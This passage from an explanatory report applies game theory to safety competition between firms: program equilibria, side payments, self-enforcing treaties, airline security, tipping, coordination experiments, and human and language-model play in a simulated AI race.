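2. If a proof of the statement exists, the program will find it and be Safe, which makes the statement true. Anyone can prove this much from the program's text.
3. By Löb's theorem, a proof of the statement itself therefore exists. Both copies find it, and both are Safe.

A real program can't search forever, but Duclaux and colleagues cite a proof that the result still holds if the program considers only proofs up to some large enough length. The program is also hard to exploit, because it is never Safe against a program that will be Fast, as long as its logic proves only true statements. In practice, though, it may be impossible to prove anything about what a program such as a large neural network will do, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024).

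*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives the other design, which runs the rival program instead of reasoning about it. With a small probability ε, it plays Safe immediately. Otherwise it simulates the rival playing against it and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one plays Safe immediately, and all the others copy it back up the chain. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with each simulation taking the place of an earlier round. If ε is 5%, a rival that always plays Fast gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below 3. With the two firms' payoffs, no program can get more than 3 against this one if ε is at most 1/3.

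Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the simulating program and three kinds of proof-searching program all cooperate in any pairing if ε and one program's tolerance for it are set suitably. None of them cooperates with the program that demands an exact match.

Simulation is harder with a third player because, if each program simulates the two others, new simulations start faster than old ones end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how many layers of simulation there will be. The programs can then reach nearly all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of those outcomes without the shared list.

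Firms rarely see each other's full plans. Suppose B's program recognises an always-Fast rival only with probability d, and plays Safe when it fails to. A rival that always plays Fast expects 5(1 − d) + d, so playing Safe is at least as good for it if d ≥ 1/2. The general condition is d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), the same as the one for δ under Grim. Detecting a cheat in advance half the time therefore deters cheating as well as punishing it in every later round does when each round counts half as much as the one before. In prisoner's dilemma experiments with partly visible programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency raised both the level of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the level that emerged when successful programs spread.

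### Why offers of payment can go wrong

In Varian's mechanism, each firm offered the other 2 for being Safe, and neither gained by changing its offer. This result depended on restricting each firm to payments that varied only with what the other firm did. Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005) lets players make any binding offer, including one that depends on both players' choices.

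Suppose B still offers 2 if A is Safe. A now replaces its own offer with two promises. It will pay B 1.1 if B is Safe while A is Fast, and 2.5 if both are Safe. With all payments included, the game becomes:

| | B is Safe | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Safe | 2.5, 3.5 | 2, 3 |
| A is Fast | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Safe is dominant for B, so A goes Fast and gets 3.9 instead of 3, while B gets 1.1. The total falls from 6 to 5. A never pays the promised 2.5, but the promise gives B a reason to be Safe and makes it too expensive for A to be Safe as well. B could try the same trick on A.

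Jackson and Wilkie conclude that players use side payments to change the game to their own advantage, which may or may not help the group. They assumed full information, costless bargaining and perfect enforcement, the conditions under which many economists, following Coase, expect an efficient deal. Such offers do lead to efficiency in some versions of the overused commons, but not in voluntary contributions to a public good or in Cournot's game. They can even make the outcome inefficient in a game that had an efficient equilibrium without them.

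The remedy may be to allow fewer kinds of offer or to change how players make them. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a later analysis of two-player games, finds that taking turns to make offers preserves more efficient outcomes than making them simultaneously. Players may still reject an offer, however. In the experiment in *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, binding payments reduced conflict, but 30% of the people who received an offer rejected it.

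### Treaties that no court enforces

Sovereign states have no court above them to hold them to a pledge, so a treaty lasts only if its members want to stay in it. In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett modelled how much such a treaty can achieve. In his model, the members do whatever is best for them jointly. If one leaves, the rest switch to whatever is best for those who remain, and they cannot threaten to do anything else.

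If one of the eleven firms leaves a treaty that includes them all, the other ten stay Safe, like the clients of the kinder mediator, and the leaver gains. A firm also gains by leaving a treaty of any size from ten down to six, so the treaty shrinks until five members remain. Five is Schelling's k, the smallest group that gains from restraint. If one of the five left, the other four would go Fast and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1.2 to 1, so all five stay.

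Barrett's result is that a larger treaty can enforce itself only if its members gain less from cooperating. Suppose a Safe firm gets just 0.11 for each other Safe firm. Restraint is then worthwhile only if all eleven firms take part. Any departure would end the treaty, so no firm leaves. But each member gets 1.1, hardly more than the 1 it would get without a treaty.

Members can also keep a treaty together by asking less of each other. Suppose ten firms each decide how many tests to run. Each test is worth 1 to every firm, including the one that runs it, and running q tests costs a firm q²/2. Acting alone, each firm runs one test and nets 9.5. If all ten did what is best for the group, each would run ten tests and net 50. The table shows the largest treaty that holds together for each share of the members' joint optimum it might require.

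| Share demanded | Members | Tests per member | Each member gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 25.5 | 24.8 |

Three firms join the most demanding treaty. All ten join the least demanding one, which does far better but still gives each firm only about half of the 50 it would get from full cooperation.

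A clause that cancelled the treaty as soon as anyone left would restore the mediator's threat. But the remaining members would have good reason to sign a new treaty the next day, and a member thinking of leaving would know that.

### Would identical reasoners need a device at all?

Some writers think that rational players in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate even without binding agreements, mediators or conditional commitments. Anatol Rapoport made the argument in 1966, and Douglas Hofstadter, who called the idea superrationality, made it independently in 1983. In their view, the two firms will make the same choice because they face the same payoffs and reason equally well, so whatever argument convinces one will convince the other. Each firm gets 3 if both choose Safe and 1 if both choose Fast, so a rational firm would choose Safe.

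*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) turns this into a formal rule. In a "co-action equilibrium", each player chooses the probability p of being Safe that would be best if the other chose the same p. For the two firms, the expected payoff is 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p². This is highest at p = 1, so both firms are always Safe. With S at 0, p = 1 is best whenever T is no more than twice R. If T were 7, the best p would be 5/6, and each firm's expected payoff would be about 3.08.

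The economist Ken Binmore set out the standard reply at length in 1994. As Sasidevan and Sinha summarise it, the argument works only by limiting the players to outcomes where both make the same choice, which turns two separate decisions into one collective decision. Similarity may explain why the choices match, but it doesn't make one cause the other. If B is going to choose Safe, A would get 5 by choosing Fast, and A's choice comes too late to change B's. Two firms that reason identically and correctly will both notice this and choose Fast.

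Sasidevan and Sinha answer that their players can end up in any of the four cells, because they may randomize. This seems to meet only part of the objection. A player in their model still never considers what would happen if it changed its own p and the other player didn't, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium depends on that comparison.

Hofstadter's and Binmore's arguments both depend on an assumption about a choice that nobody makes. Hofstadter's works only if a Safe firm believes that if it had gone Fast, its rival would have too. Binmore's works only if the firm treats its rival's choice as fixed, even when it is sure that the two choices will match. Philosophers know this as a form of Newcomb's problem, which is about whether to judge an act only by what it causes or also by what it indicates.

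Even a firm that accepts Hofstadter's view has reason to choose Safe only if it thinks its rival is similar enough to make the same choice. If it thinks the rival will match its choice with probability m, it expects a payoff of 3m from Safe and m + 5(1 − m) from Fast, so Safe is better only if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. On Binmore's view, Fast is better whatever the value of m.

The dispute disappears once each player can see how similar the other is and base its choice on that similarity. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies what rules people should give to the agents that will play for them, and Tennenholtz's program is an early example of such a rule. A firm that submits a different program causes its rival's program to play Fast, so even a firm that considers only what its choice causes has reason to submit the matching program.

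## Move a group from an unsafe equilibrium to a safe one and keep it there

Sometimes safe conduct is already an equilibrium, but the group is stuck in a worse one. The group then doesn't need a permanent fine or contract. Someone has to get enough players to switch that the rest want to follow, and the new equilibrium has to be stable enough to last.

### When one airline's security depends on another's

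In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, in Scotland. The bag that held it had travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the flight, and neither of the last two airports inspected it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models the problem that uninspected transfer bags create for airlines.

Two airlines each decide whether to pay c to screen the bags they check in. An airline that doesn't screen loses a plane to one of its own bags with probability p. With probability q, it passes on a bag that destroys the other airline's plane. Neither has time to screen transferred bags. An airline that suffers an attack loses L, and a second bomb wouldn't add to the loss.

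1. If B screens, A's only danger comes from its own bags. Screening saves A an expected pL, so it is worthwhile if c is below pL.
2. If B doesn't screen, A expects to lose qL even if it screens. If A doesn't screen either, it expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL, because B's bomb matters only if A's own bags haven't already caused the loss.
3. The difference is p(1 − q)L. Screening is now worthwhile only if c is below this smaller amount.

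Kunreuther and Heal's example has p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. The table shows each airline's expected cost, with A's first.

| | B screens | B doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| A doesn't screen | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

Screening saves an airline 200 if the other airline also screens, but only 180 if it doesn't. If screening costs 185, it is worth doing only when the other airline does it too, so both screening and neither screening are equilibria. The airlines can be stuck with neither screening and pay 280 each, when they would pay 185 each if both screened. This is a stag hunt, but a cost below 180 or above 200 would make it a different game.

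| Cost of screening | Equilibria | Would both gain if both screened? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both screen | Yes, and they do |
| 180 to 200 | Both screen, or neither does | Yes |
| 200 to 280 | Neither screens | Yes, but this is a prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | No |

Adding more airlines hardly changes these limits, because a bomb can explode only once and each airline is less likely to receive it. A computer virus is worse, because one infected machine can infect all the others. The next table uses the same p, q and L and gives the highest cost at which protection is worthwhile for a player when nobody else has it.

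| Number of players | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 180 | 181 | 181 | 181 |
| Computers on one network | 180 | 131 | 77 | 27 |

On a very large network of unprotected machines, it isn't worth paying anything to protect one of them. Fires in a block of flats are an intermediate case, since a fire usually reaches only the nearest floors. If fire can reach a flat from four others, its owner is in the same position as the owner of one computer on a network of five, however tall the building is.

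A small fine should get two airlines out of the bad equilibrium. If the fine for not screening were slightly more than 5, screening would be the dominant strategy, so neither airline would pay it and each would save 95. On a network of ten computers, if protection costs 185, the fine would need to be about 108.

Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that a trade association could refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. This would protect its members from other airlines' unscreened bags, so screening would again save each member the full 200. An insurer that covered both airlines could require both to screen, whereas one that covers only one airline has no reason to care about the harm its client does to the other.

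### Whom to pay first

Some members of a group tip it if their switch to the safe choice makes everyone else want to follow. In a second paper, *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) ask which members to start with. In their example, three airlines each face a loss of 1,000, and Airline 3 is the most dangerous to the others.

| | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
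| Chance that its bags destroy its own plane | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that its bags destroy a given rival's plane | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Cost of screening | 85 | 85 | 200 |
| Value of screening if nobody else does | 63 | 63 | 162 |
| Payment needed to screen alone | 22 | 22 | 38 |
| Expected cost if nobody screens | 433 | 433 | 352 |
| Cost if all screen | 85 | 85 | 200 |

Airline 1 is cheaper to persuade than airline 3, but paying only airline 1 would achieve little, because airline 2 would then value screening at 70, less than the 85 it costs. If airline 3 screens, the value of screening to each of the others rises to at least 90, so both would screen too. A payment of 38 to airline 3 is therefore enough to get all three to screen. Airlines 1 and 2 would each save 348, so they could easily make the payment themselves.

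In general, Heal and Kunreuther find that the smallest group that can tip the others consists of the members whose lack of protection does the most harm to everyone else. Their claim that the cheapest group to pay is always the smallest seems too strong, because their proof shows only that the cheapest group has no unnecessary members. Suppose screening cost 75 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 199 for airline 3. Paying airline 3 would cost 37. Paying airlines 1 and 2 would cost 12 each, or 24 in total, and airline 3 would then follow, because screening would be worth 200 to it. It is safer to work out the cost of each group that could tip the rest.

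These payments are based on the assumption that each airline expects to be the only one to switch. If airline 3 believed the others would follow, it would need no payment to move. A promise to cover its shortfall only if the other airlines stayed out could cost nothing, for the same reason that promised payments can support any existing equilibrium for free.

A member who can tip the group may also be able to tip it back. In an example from Heal and Kunreuther (2010), retold here with firms, ten firms all start Fast. A Safe firm gets 1 for each other Safe firm, while a Fast firm gets 0.91 times its number, so firm 1 gets 0.91 and firm 10 gets 9.1. If firm 10 becomes Safe, firm 1 gains by joining it, because it gets 1 instead of 0.91. Firm 2 then has two Safe partners and gets 2 instead of 1.82 by joining them, and each remaining firm follows in turn until all ten are Safe. If firm 5 had moved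 first instead, firms 1 to 4 would have followed, but firm 6 would have stayed Fast, because five Safe partners would have given it only 5, less than the 5.46 it gets from being Fast.

All ten firms playing Safe isn't quite an equilibrium, although Heal and Kunreuther call it one. Firm 10 gets 9 and would get 9.1 by switching back to Fast. If it did, firm 9 would have eight Safe partners and prefer the 8.19 it would get from Fast, and the rest would switch one after another. The other nine must therefore keep paying firm 10 at least 0.1. They can afford it, since together they are about 40 better off than when everyone was Fast.

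Similar shifts have happened in practice. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) describes how unleaded petrol spread after the United States had paid for the new engines and refineries it required. Germany adopted it before Italy, and parts of Italy then sold it before the law required it, because German tourists arrived by car. The paper also cites evidence that each country's ratification of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, made others more likely to ratify. Early adopters of unleaded petrol, though, helped others mainly by making the change cheaper, whereas airline 3 helps by removing a danger.

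Tipping requires that one player's switch makes others more willing to switch. Vaccination can have the opposite effect, because a person surrounded by vaccinated people has less to fear from the disease. Paying a few people to be vaccinated may then lead others to skip it. Tipping is also impossible in the airline model if losses simply add up, so that two bombs do twice the damage of one. Screening then saves an airline pL whatever the others do, so no airline's choice affects another's. But if attackers look for the weakest target, every airline that starts screening increases the danger to those that don't, which makes the group easier to tip.

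### The weakest member, the best member or the sum

Which members matter most also depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a group's protection may equal the smallest or the largest contribution, though economists had usually assumed it was the sum of them all. The smallest contribution sets the level of protection when each landowner on an island maintains part of a sea wall, because the water comes in at the lowest point. The largest does so when several people each maintain a defence against the same missile and one hit is enough. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the same three cases for the reliability of systems that many people maintain.

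To see who free-rides in each case, suppose each unit of effort costs 1. At a safety level of X, one more unit of safety is worth 5(1 − X/10) to firm A and 2(1 − X/10) to firm B. If each had to provide all its own safety, A would stop at 8 and B at 5.

| What safety depends on | Equilibrium efforts | Who free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | A 8, B 0 | B, which values safety less |
| Smallest effort | Any equal efforts from 0 to 5 | Nobody |
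| Largest effort | A 8, B 0, or A 0, B 5 | Whichever firm expects the other to act |

When safety depends on the sum of the firms' efforts, A would provide 8 on its own, and at that level another unit is worth only 0.4 to B. When safety depends on the smallest effort, neither firm can free-ride, because any effort it withholds reduces its own safety too. But neither gains by doing more than the other, so they can get stuck at any level up to 5, and B has too little interest in safety to go higher. A would do better to help B pay for safety than to increase its own effort.

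When only the largest effort matters, the firm that cares more about protection may do nothing. If B provides 5, A gets a benefit of 18.75 without any effort of its own. If A raised the level to 8 itself, it would be left with only 24 − 8 = 16. The firms need to agree on who will act, and a subsidy to both could pay for the same protection twice.

### How sure a player must be before switching

Players may stay at the worse equilibrium because they doubt that others will leave it. Risk dominance, which helped predict when people would cooperate in repeated games, also measures this obstacle. The risk-dominant choice is the best one when the other player is equally likely to make either choice.

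As noted earlier, if both firms lose D whenever either is Fast, Safe is worth choosing when the other firm will be Safe with probability at least 1/(D − 1).

| D | Each gets if both are Safe | Each gets if both are Fast | Confidence needed to be Safe | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 2/3 | Fast |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 1/2 | Neither |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 1/3 | Safe |

With D = 2.5, both firms know they would each be 4.5 better off if both were Safe. But a firm should still be Fast unless it is at least 2/3 confident that its rival will be Safe. Reassurance would help, and so would insurance for a firm that is Safe while its rival is Fast. A payout of 0.5 in that case would reduce fear from 1 to 0.5 and the confidence needed from 2/3 to 1/2.

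In any stag hunt, the confidence a player needs that the other will cooperate is fear/(fear − greed). For the two airlines, fear is 5 and greed is −15, so each should screen if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the other will. If screening cost 195 instead of 185, the figure would be 75%. A small change in cost can therefore make it much harder or easier to get screening started, even when both equilibria remain.

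### Experiments on getting stuck and getting out

The doubts grow in a larger group. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed this in 1990 with groups of 14 to 16 people. Each person chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus $0.10 times their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Everyone choosing the same number was an equilibrium, whichever number it was.

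Over repeated rounds, choices in the large groups fell, and the lowest became 1. Pairs who stayed together mostly reached 7. The payoffs help explain the difference. Someone who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if another person chooses 1, so 7 beats 1 only if the chance that everybody else chooses 7 is at least a half. A player with one partner therefore needs to be at least 50% sure that the partner will choose 7, while a player with 14 others who choose independently needs to be about 95% sure of each.

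In an experiment published in 2006, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper studied how groups that had already failed to coordinate could recover. Groups of four played the employees of a firm. Each employee chose to work between 0 and 40 hours, at a cost of 5 an hour, and received a bonus for every hour worked by whoever worked least. The bonus was 6 at first, and groups typically settled on little work. Raising it to 8, 10 or 14 improved coordination. Everyone working 40 hours was already an equilibrium at a bonus of 6, but the raise lowered the confidence needed to try for it. Choosing 40 hours over none requires an 83% chance that all three others will do the same when the bonus is 6, and a 63% chance when it is 8.

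Brandts and Cooper found that a large raise worked no better than a small one, even though a larger bonus lowers the required confidence further. Perhaps any raise gave people an occasion to try again together. Once a group had reached a higher level, cutting the bonus had little effect. This suggests that a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect, at least in a small, fixed group whose members can see the result of each round.

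Players may also be stuck because they don't know how much their effort achieves. *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability on system reliability* (Makino, Akai and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 72 students in Japan. In each round the computer paired the students at random and gave each 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on maintaining their own machine. Each earned another 25 tokens if the system formed by the pair's two machines worked. Half the students played with a series system, which needs both machines to work, and half with a parallel system, which needs only one. For the first 30 rounds they knew only that spending more never made a machine less reliable, but for the last 30 they had a table showing how likely a machine was to work at each level of spending.

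| | Series, no table | Series, with table | Parallel, no table | Parallel, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens spent | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Chance that the system works | 31% | 49% | 75% | 78% |
| Average earnings per round | 22.7 | 27.3 | 35.2 | 36.4 |

In the series system, both players spending 0 is an equilibrium that earns each of them 21. Both spending 6 is another, and it earns each of them 34.25. Without the table, students did barely better than in the worse equilibrium. With the table, they spent less and the system worked more often, because fewer spent very much or very little. An uneven split wastes effort. If both spend 6, the system works 81% of the time, but if one spends 12 and the other nothing, it works only 19% of the time.

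The parallel system has equilibria in which one player spends 6 tokens and the other none, and another in which both spend 2. Makino and colleagues give the latter as 3 each, but the third token adds no reliability. The average of 2.5 with the table is between the averages for these two patterns, 3 and 2.

The students always received the table second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But practice alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement in the series system, because its reliability was falling before the students saw the table and rose afterwards. Before they had the table, students who had suffered more accidents also spent less on maintenance, which made further accidents more likely. That pattern disappeared once they had the table. Publishing what precautions achieve may therefore help a group coordinate, even if it doesn't change anybody's payoffs.

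### Checking that the safe equilibrium will last

A group that has reached the safe equilibrium may still lose it. Five checks help show how easily that could happen.

1. *Strictness.* Does each player lose something by switching alone, or only gain nothing?
2. *Faulty players.* How many players can switch, for whatever reason, before someone else wants to follow?
3. *Coalitions.* Could some of the players gain by switching together?
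4. *Mistakes.* Would players still want to be Safe if they knew that others sometimes slip?
5. *Newcomers.* Does the equilibrium survive if new players arrive who aren't Safe?

The equilibrium in which all three airlines screen is not strict. Airline 3 pays 200 to avoid an expected loss of exactly 200, so it could stop without losing anything. If it did, screening would be worth only 70 to each of the others, and they would stop too. A small payment to airline 3 for screening, or a small fine for stopping, would give it a reason to continue.

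*Beyond Dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai, 2023) proposes a measure of how well an equilibrium withstands faulty players. The critical mass of an equilibrium is the smallest number m such that, whenever at least m players follow the equilibrium, following it is a best response for each of them, whatever the others do. Resilience is the total number of players minus the critical mass. A dominant choice has a critical mass of 1. If the critical mass is the whole group, resilience is 0, and one deviant can be enough to make another player deviate.

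In the earlier game, a Safe firm gets 0.3 for each other Safe firm, and a Fast firm gets 1 plus 0.2 for each Safe firm. Safe is at least as good as Fast if ten or more other firms are Safe, so the critical mass is 11. With 12 firms, all Safe is an equilibrium, but its resilience is only 1, because if two firms fail, the other ten do better by going Fast. With 21 firms, the resilience is 10.

The measure also applies to an equilibrium that someone wants to break. Kalai and Kalai imagine 100,000 citizens living under a government that jails one rebel, chosen at random, for a day. A rebel gets 2 if free and −1 if jailed, and a citizen who submits gets 0. A lone rebel is certain to be jailed, so submission by everyone is an equilibrium. But its resilience is 0, because if one person rebels, everyone else does better by joining. If the government instead jails up to 100 rebels for a year each,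 and each jailed rebel gets −365, a rebellion needs 18,350 people before it is worth joining.

An equilibrium can pass other tests and still have this weakness. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a producer chooses which of two kinds of chip to make, and many users must choose the same kind. The producer strongly prefers one kind, and everyone choosing it is the only equilibrium. That equilibrium is strict, no coalition can improve on it, and it survives small mistakes. But if an accident forces the producer to make the other kind, every user has made the wrong choice. A safety arrangement that depends on one auditor or one supplier has the same weakness. A bad equilibrium can also be highly resilient. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players choosing Fast has the highest resilience possible.

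An arrangement can also deter each firm from going Fast alone and still fail when two firms cooperate. In the original version of the game, each of the eleven firms gets 3 if all are Safe. Suppose the firms report on one another in pairs, and a firm reported as Fast pays a fine of 2.5. A firm that goes Fast alone gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so it stays Safe. But if two partners both go Fast and neither reports the other, each gets 4.6. Having someone else do the checking would help, as would changing the pairs at random and examining past records.

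Mistakes matter most when one person's mistake spoils the result for everyone. In the experiment with numbers from 1 to 7, suppose each person in a group of 15 means to choose 7 but chooses 1 by mistake 5% of the time. The chance that all 14 others choose 7 is then 49%, and it must be above 50% for 7 to be a better choice than 1. With a mistake rate of 1%, the chance is 87%.

Over time, risk dominance affects which way mistakes tend to push a group. Suppose many firms meet in random pairs, play the game with the shared loss D, and choose whatever would have been best against last year's mix. With D = 4, a Safe group turns Fast only if more than two thirds of its firms play Fast by mistake in the same year, but a Fast group turns Safe once a little more than a third play Safe by mistake. With D = 2.5 the proportions are reversed, so a Safe group is easier to lose than to regain. Whoever moves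 such a group to Safe should keep some insurance or a fine in place afterwards.

Newcomers can break an equilibrium that its existing members would never have left. On the computer network, each unprotected machine makes protection less valuable to all the others, and how many unprotected machines can join before the equilibrium breaks depends on what protection costs.

| Cost of protection | Unprotected machines that the rest will tolerate |
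|---|---|
| 185 | 0 |
| 150 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 50 | 13 |

If protection costs 100, everyone still has an incentive to be protected after six unprotected newcomers join, but once a seventh joins, the existing members save money by dropping their protection. A network can prevent this by requiring protection before a machine connects, or by admitting a few newcomers at a time and waiting until they are protected before admitting more.

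## Test the design on people and on AI agents

So far, this report has used the payoffs to judge whether a fine, a treaty or a mediator would work. But people may not behave as the payoffs imply. They may misread the payoffs, like the voters who rejected charges that would have helped them. They may care about what the other player gets, in which case the numbers in the table are not their real payoffs. Or they may react to what happened earlier, so that a choice the designer analysed on its own becomes part of a longer game. A trial can reveal these problems before anyone depends on the design.

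### A hundred rounds in 1950

Tucker's payoffs came from a trial of this kind. Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would play the equilibrium that Nash had just defined. They had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play the same game 100 times. The payoffs were in cents, with Alchian's listed first.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
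|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Defecting is dominant for both men, yet Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. Both cooperated in 60 rounds, and both defected in only 14. Alchian finished with 40 cents and Williams with 65. They would have had 0 and 50 cents if both had always defected, and 50 and 100 if both had always cooperated. Together, they therefore got a little over half of the extra money that constant cooperation would have earned them over constant defection.

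Whenever both men cooperated, Williams earned twice as much as Alchian. Alchian complained in his notes during play that Williams would not share, so he was apparently comparing their winnings as well as counting his own.

Nash objected that this was not a fair test of his theory. The two men had played one game of 100 rounds, not 100 separate games, so their strategies could react to what the other player had done. Both knew which round was the last, so the only exact equilibrium outcome was still for both to defect throughout. But Nash pointed out that two players who both followed the strategy now called Grim would be very close to an equilibrium. If each man expected the other to play Grim, the most Alchian could gain by departing from it was half a cent, and the most Williams could gain was one cent, in both cases by defecting in round 100.

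Nash's objection still matters to anyone planning a trial. An experimenter testing a rule for firms that meet only once has to give each player a new partner every round. If the arrangement is between long-term rivals, the experimenter has to keep the same pairs together and decide how the game will end.

### People in an AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play companies in a technological race. They kept the players in the same pairs.

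1. In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves a company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it 1.5 steps and also earns slightly more in that round.
2. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20% chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
3. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2. If they are level, each gets 50.
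4. A winner, or a company that ties, may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of its choices that were Unsafe. A company that loses the race cannot suffer a setback.

The maximum risk, p, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Suppose each player must choose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round.

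- Two Safe players tie and earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each.
- An Unsafe player wins against a Safe one and earns 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6, but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. The Safe player earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.
- Two Unsafe players tie, and each can expect (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p).

All-Safe is therefore an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.515. All-Unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, or p ≤ 0.921. Below 0.515 only all-Unsafe is an equilibrium, between the two thresholds both are, and above 0.921 only all-Safe is.

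| Maximum risk | Equilibria with two strategies | Confidence in a Safe rival needed to be Safe | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All Unsafe | No level is enough | 64% |
| 60% | All Safe, and all Unsafe | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | All Safe, and all Unsafe | 3% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who thought there was even a small chance that their rival would choose Safe should have chosen Safe. But people chose Unsafe as often as they did at 60%.

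Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to be Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also expected each person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often that person was Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. With 105 people in one group and 136 in the other, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. The higher risk could therefore still have a small effect, but not the large one that the table suggests.

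The two-strategy analysis also leaves out some tempting plans. Suppose a player is Unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. Against a rival who is always Safe, this player stays half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player's expected payoff is 0.9 × (100 + 2.4 + 8) = 99.4, instead of the 59 from always being Safe. Once players can use this plan, always being Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risks, although it was one at 60% and 90% in the two-strategy analysis.

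The prediction still fails when such plans are added. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a game with four strategies, in which the equilibrium at a risk of 90% is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Two players who do this stay Safe throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population that strongly favours whatever earns most, Unsafe play fell from 98% at a risk of 60% to 2% at 90%. The simulation came close to the real choices only when they made players respond much more weakly to differences in earnings.

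The results from the 10% group need some caution. Fernández Domingos and Han added and recruited this group after seeing how people had behaved at the higher risks. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In a simple comparison, people played Unsafe significantly more often at 10% than at either higher risk, but the difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

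The other findings, from 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, are exploratory: the researchers looked for them after the registered hypotheses had failed. The clearest is an association between a player's choice and the rival's last move. In one of the simpler models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But in the registered type of analysis, which allows each pair its own overall tendency, the association was weaker and narrowly missed significance. The simpler model's result may therefore reflect that some pairs were more inclined to choose Unsafe than others.

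The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two full models. When a player had just been Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign. The effect of being behind is also hard to separate from a player's tendency to be Unsafe, because players who are often Unsafe tend to be ahead. An experiment could isolate the effect by starting randomly chosen players a step behind.

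A setback in this race took the winner's own earnings and harmed nobody else, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back to protect a rival or the public. Everyone also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Measuring that would require a comparison group that faced the same risk and a similar prize without a rival.

### Language models in the same race

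In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk.

The second column of the table shows the share of choices in the first five rounds that were Unsafe. The third column is based on a statistical model that predicts a player's next choice from five facts about the race. It shows the share of the model's predictive weight that falls on the rival's last move.

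| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight on the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

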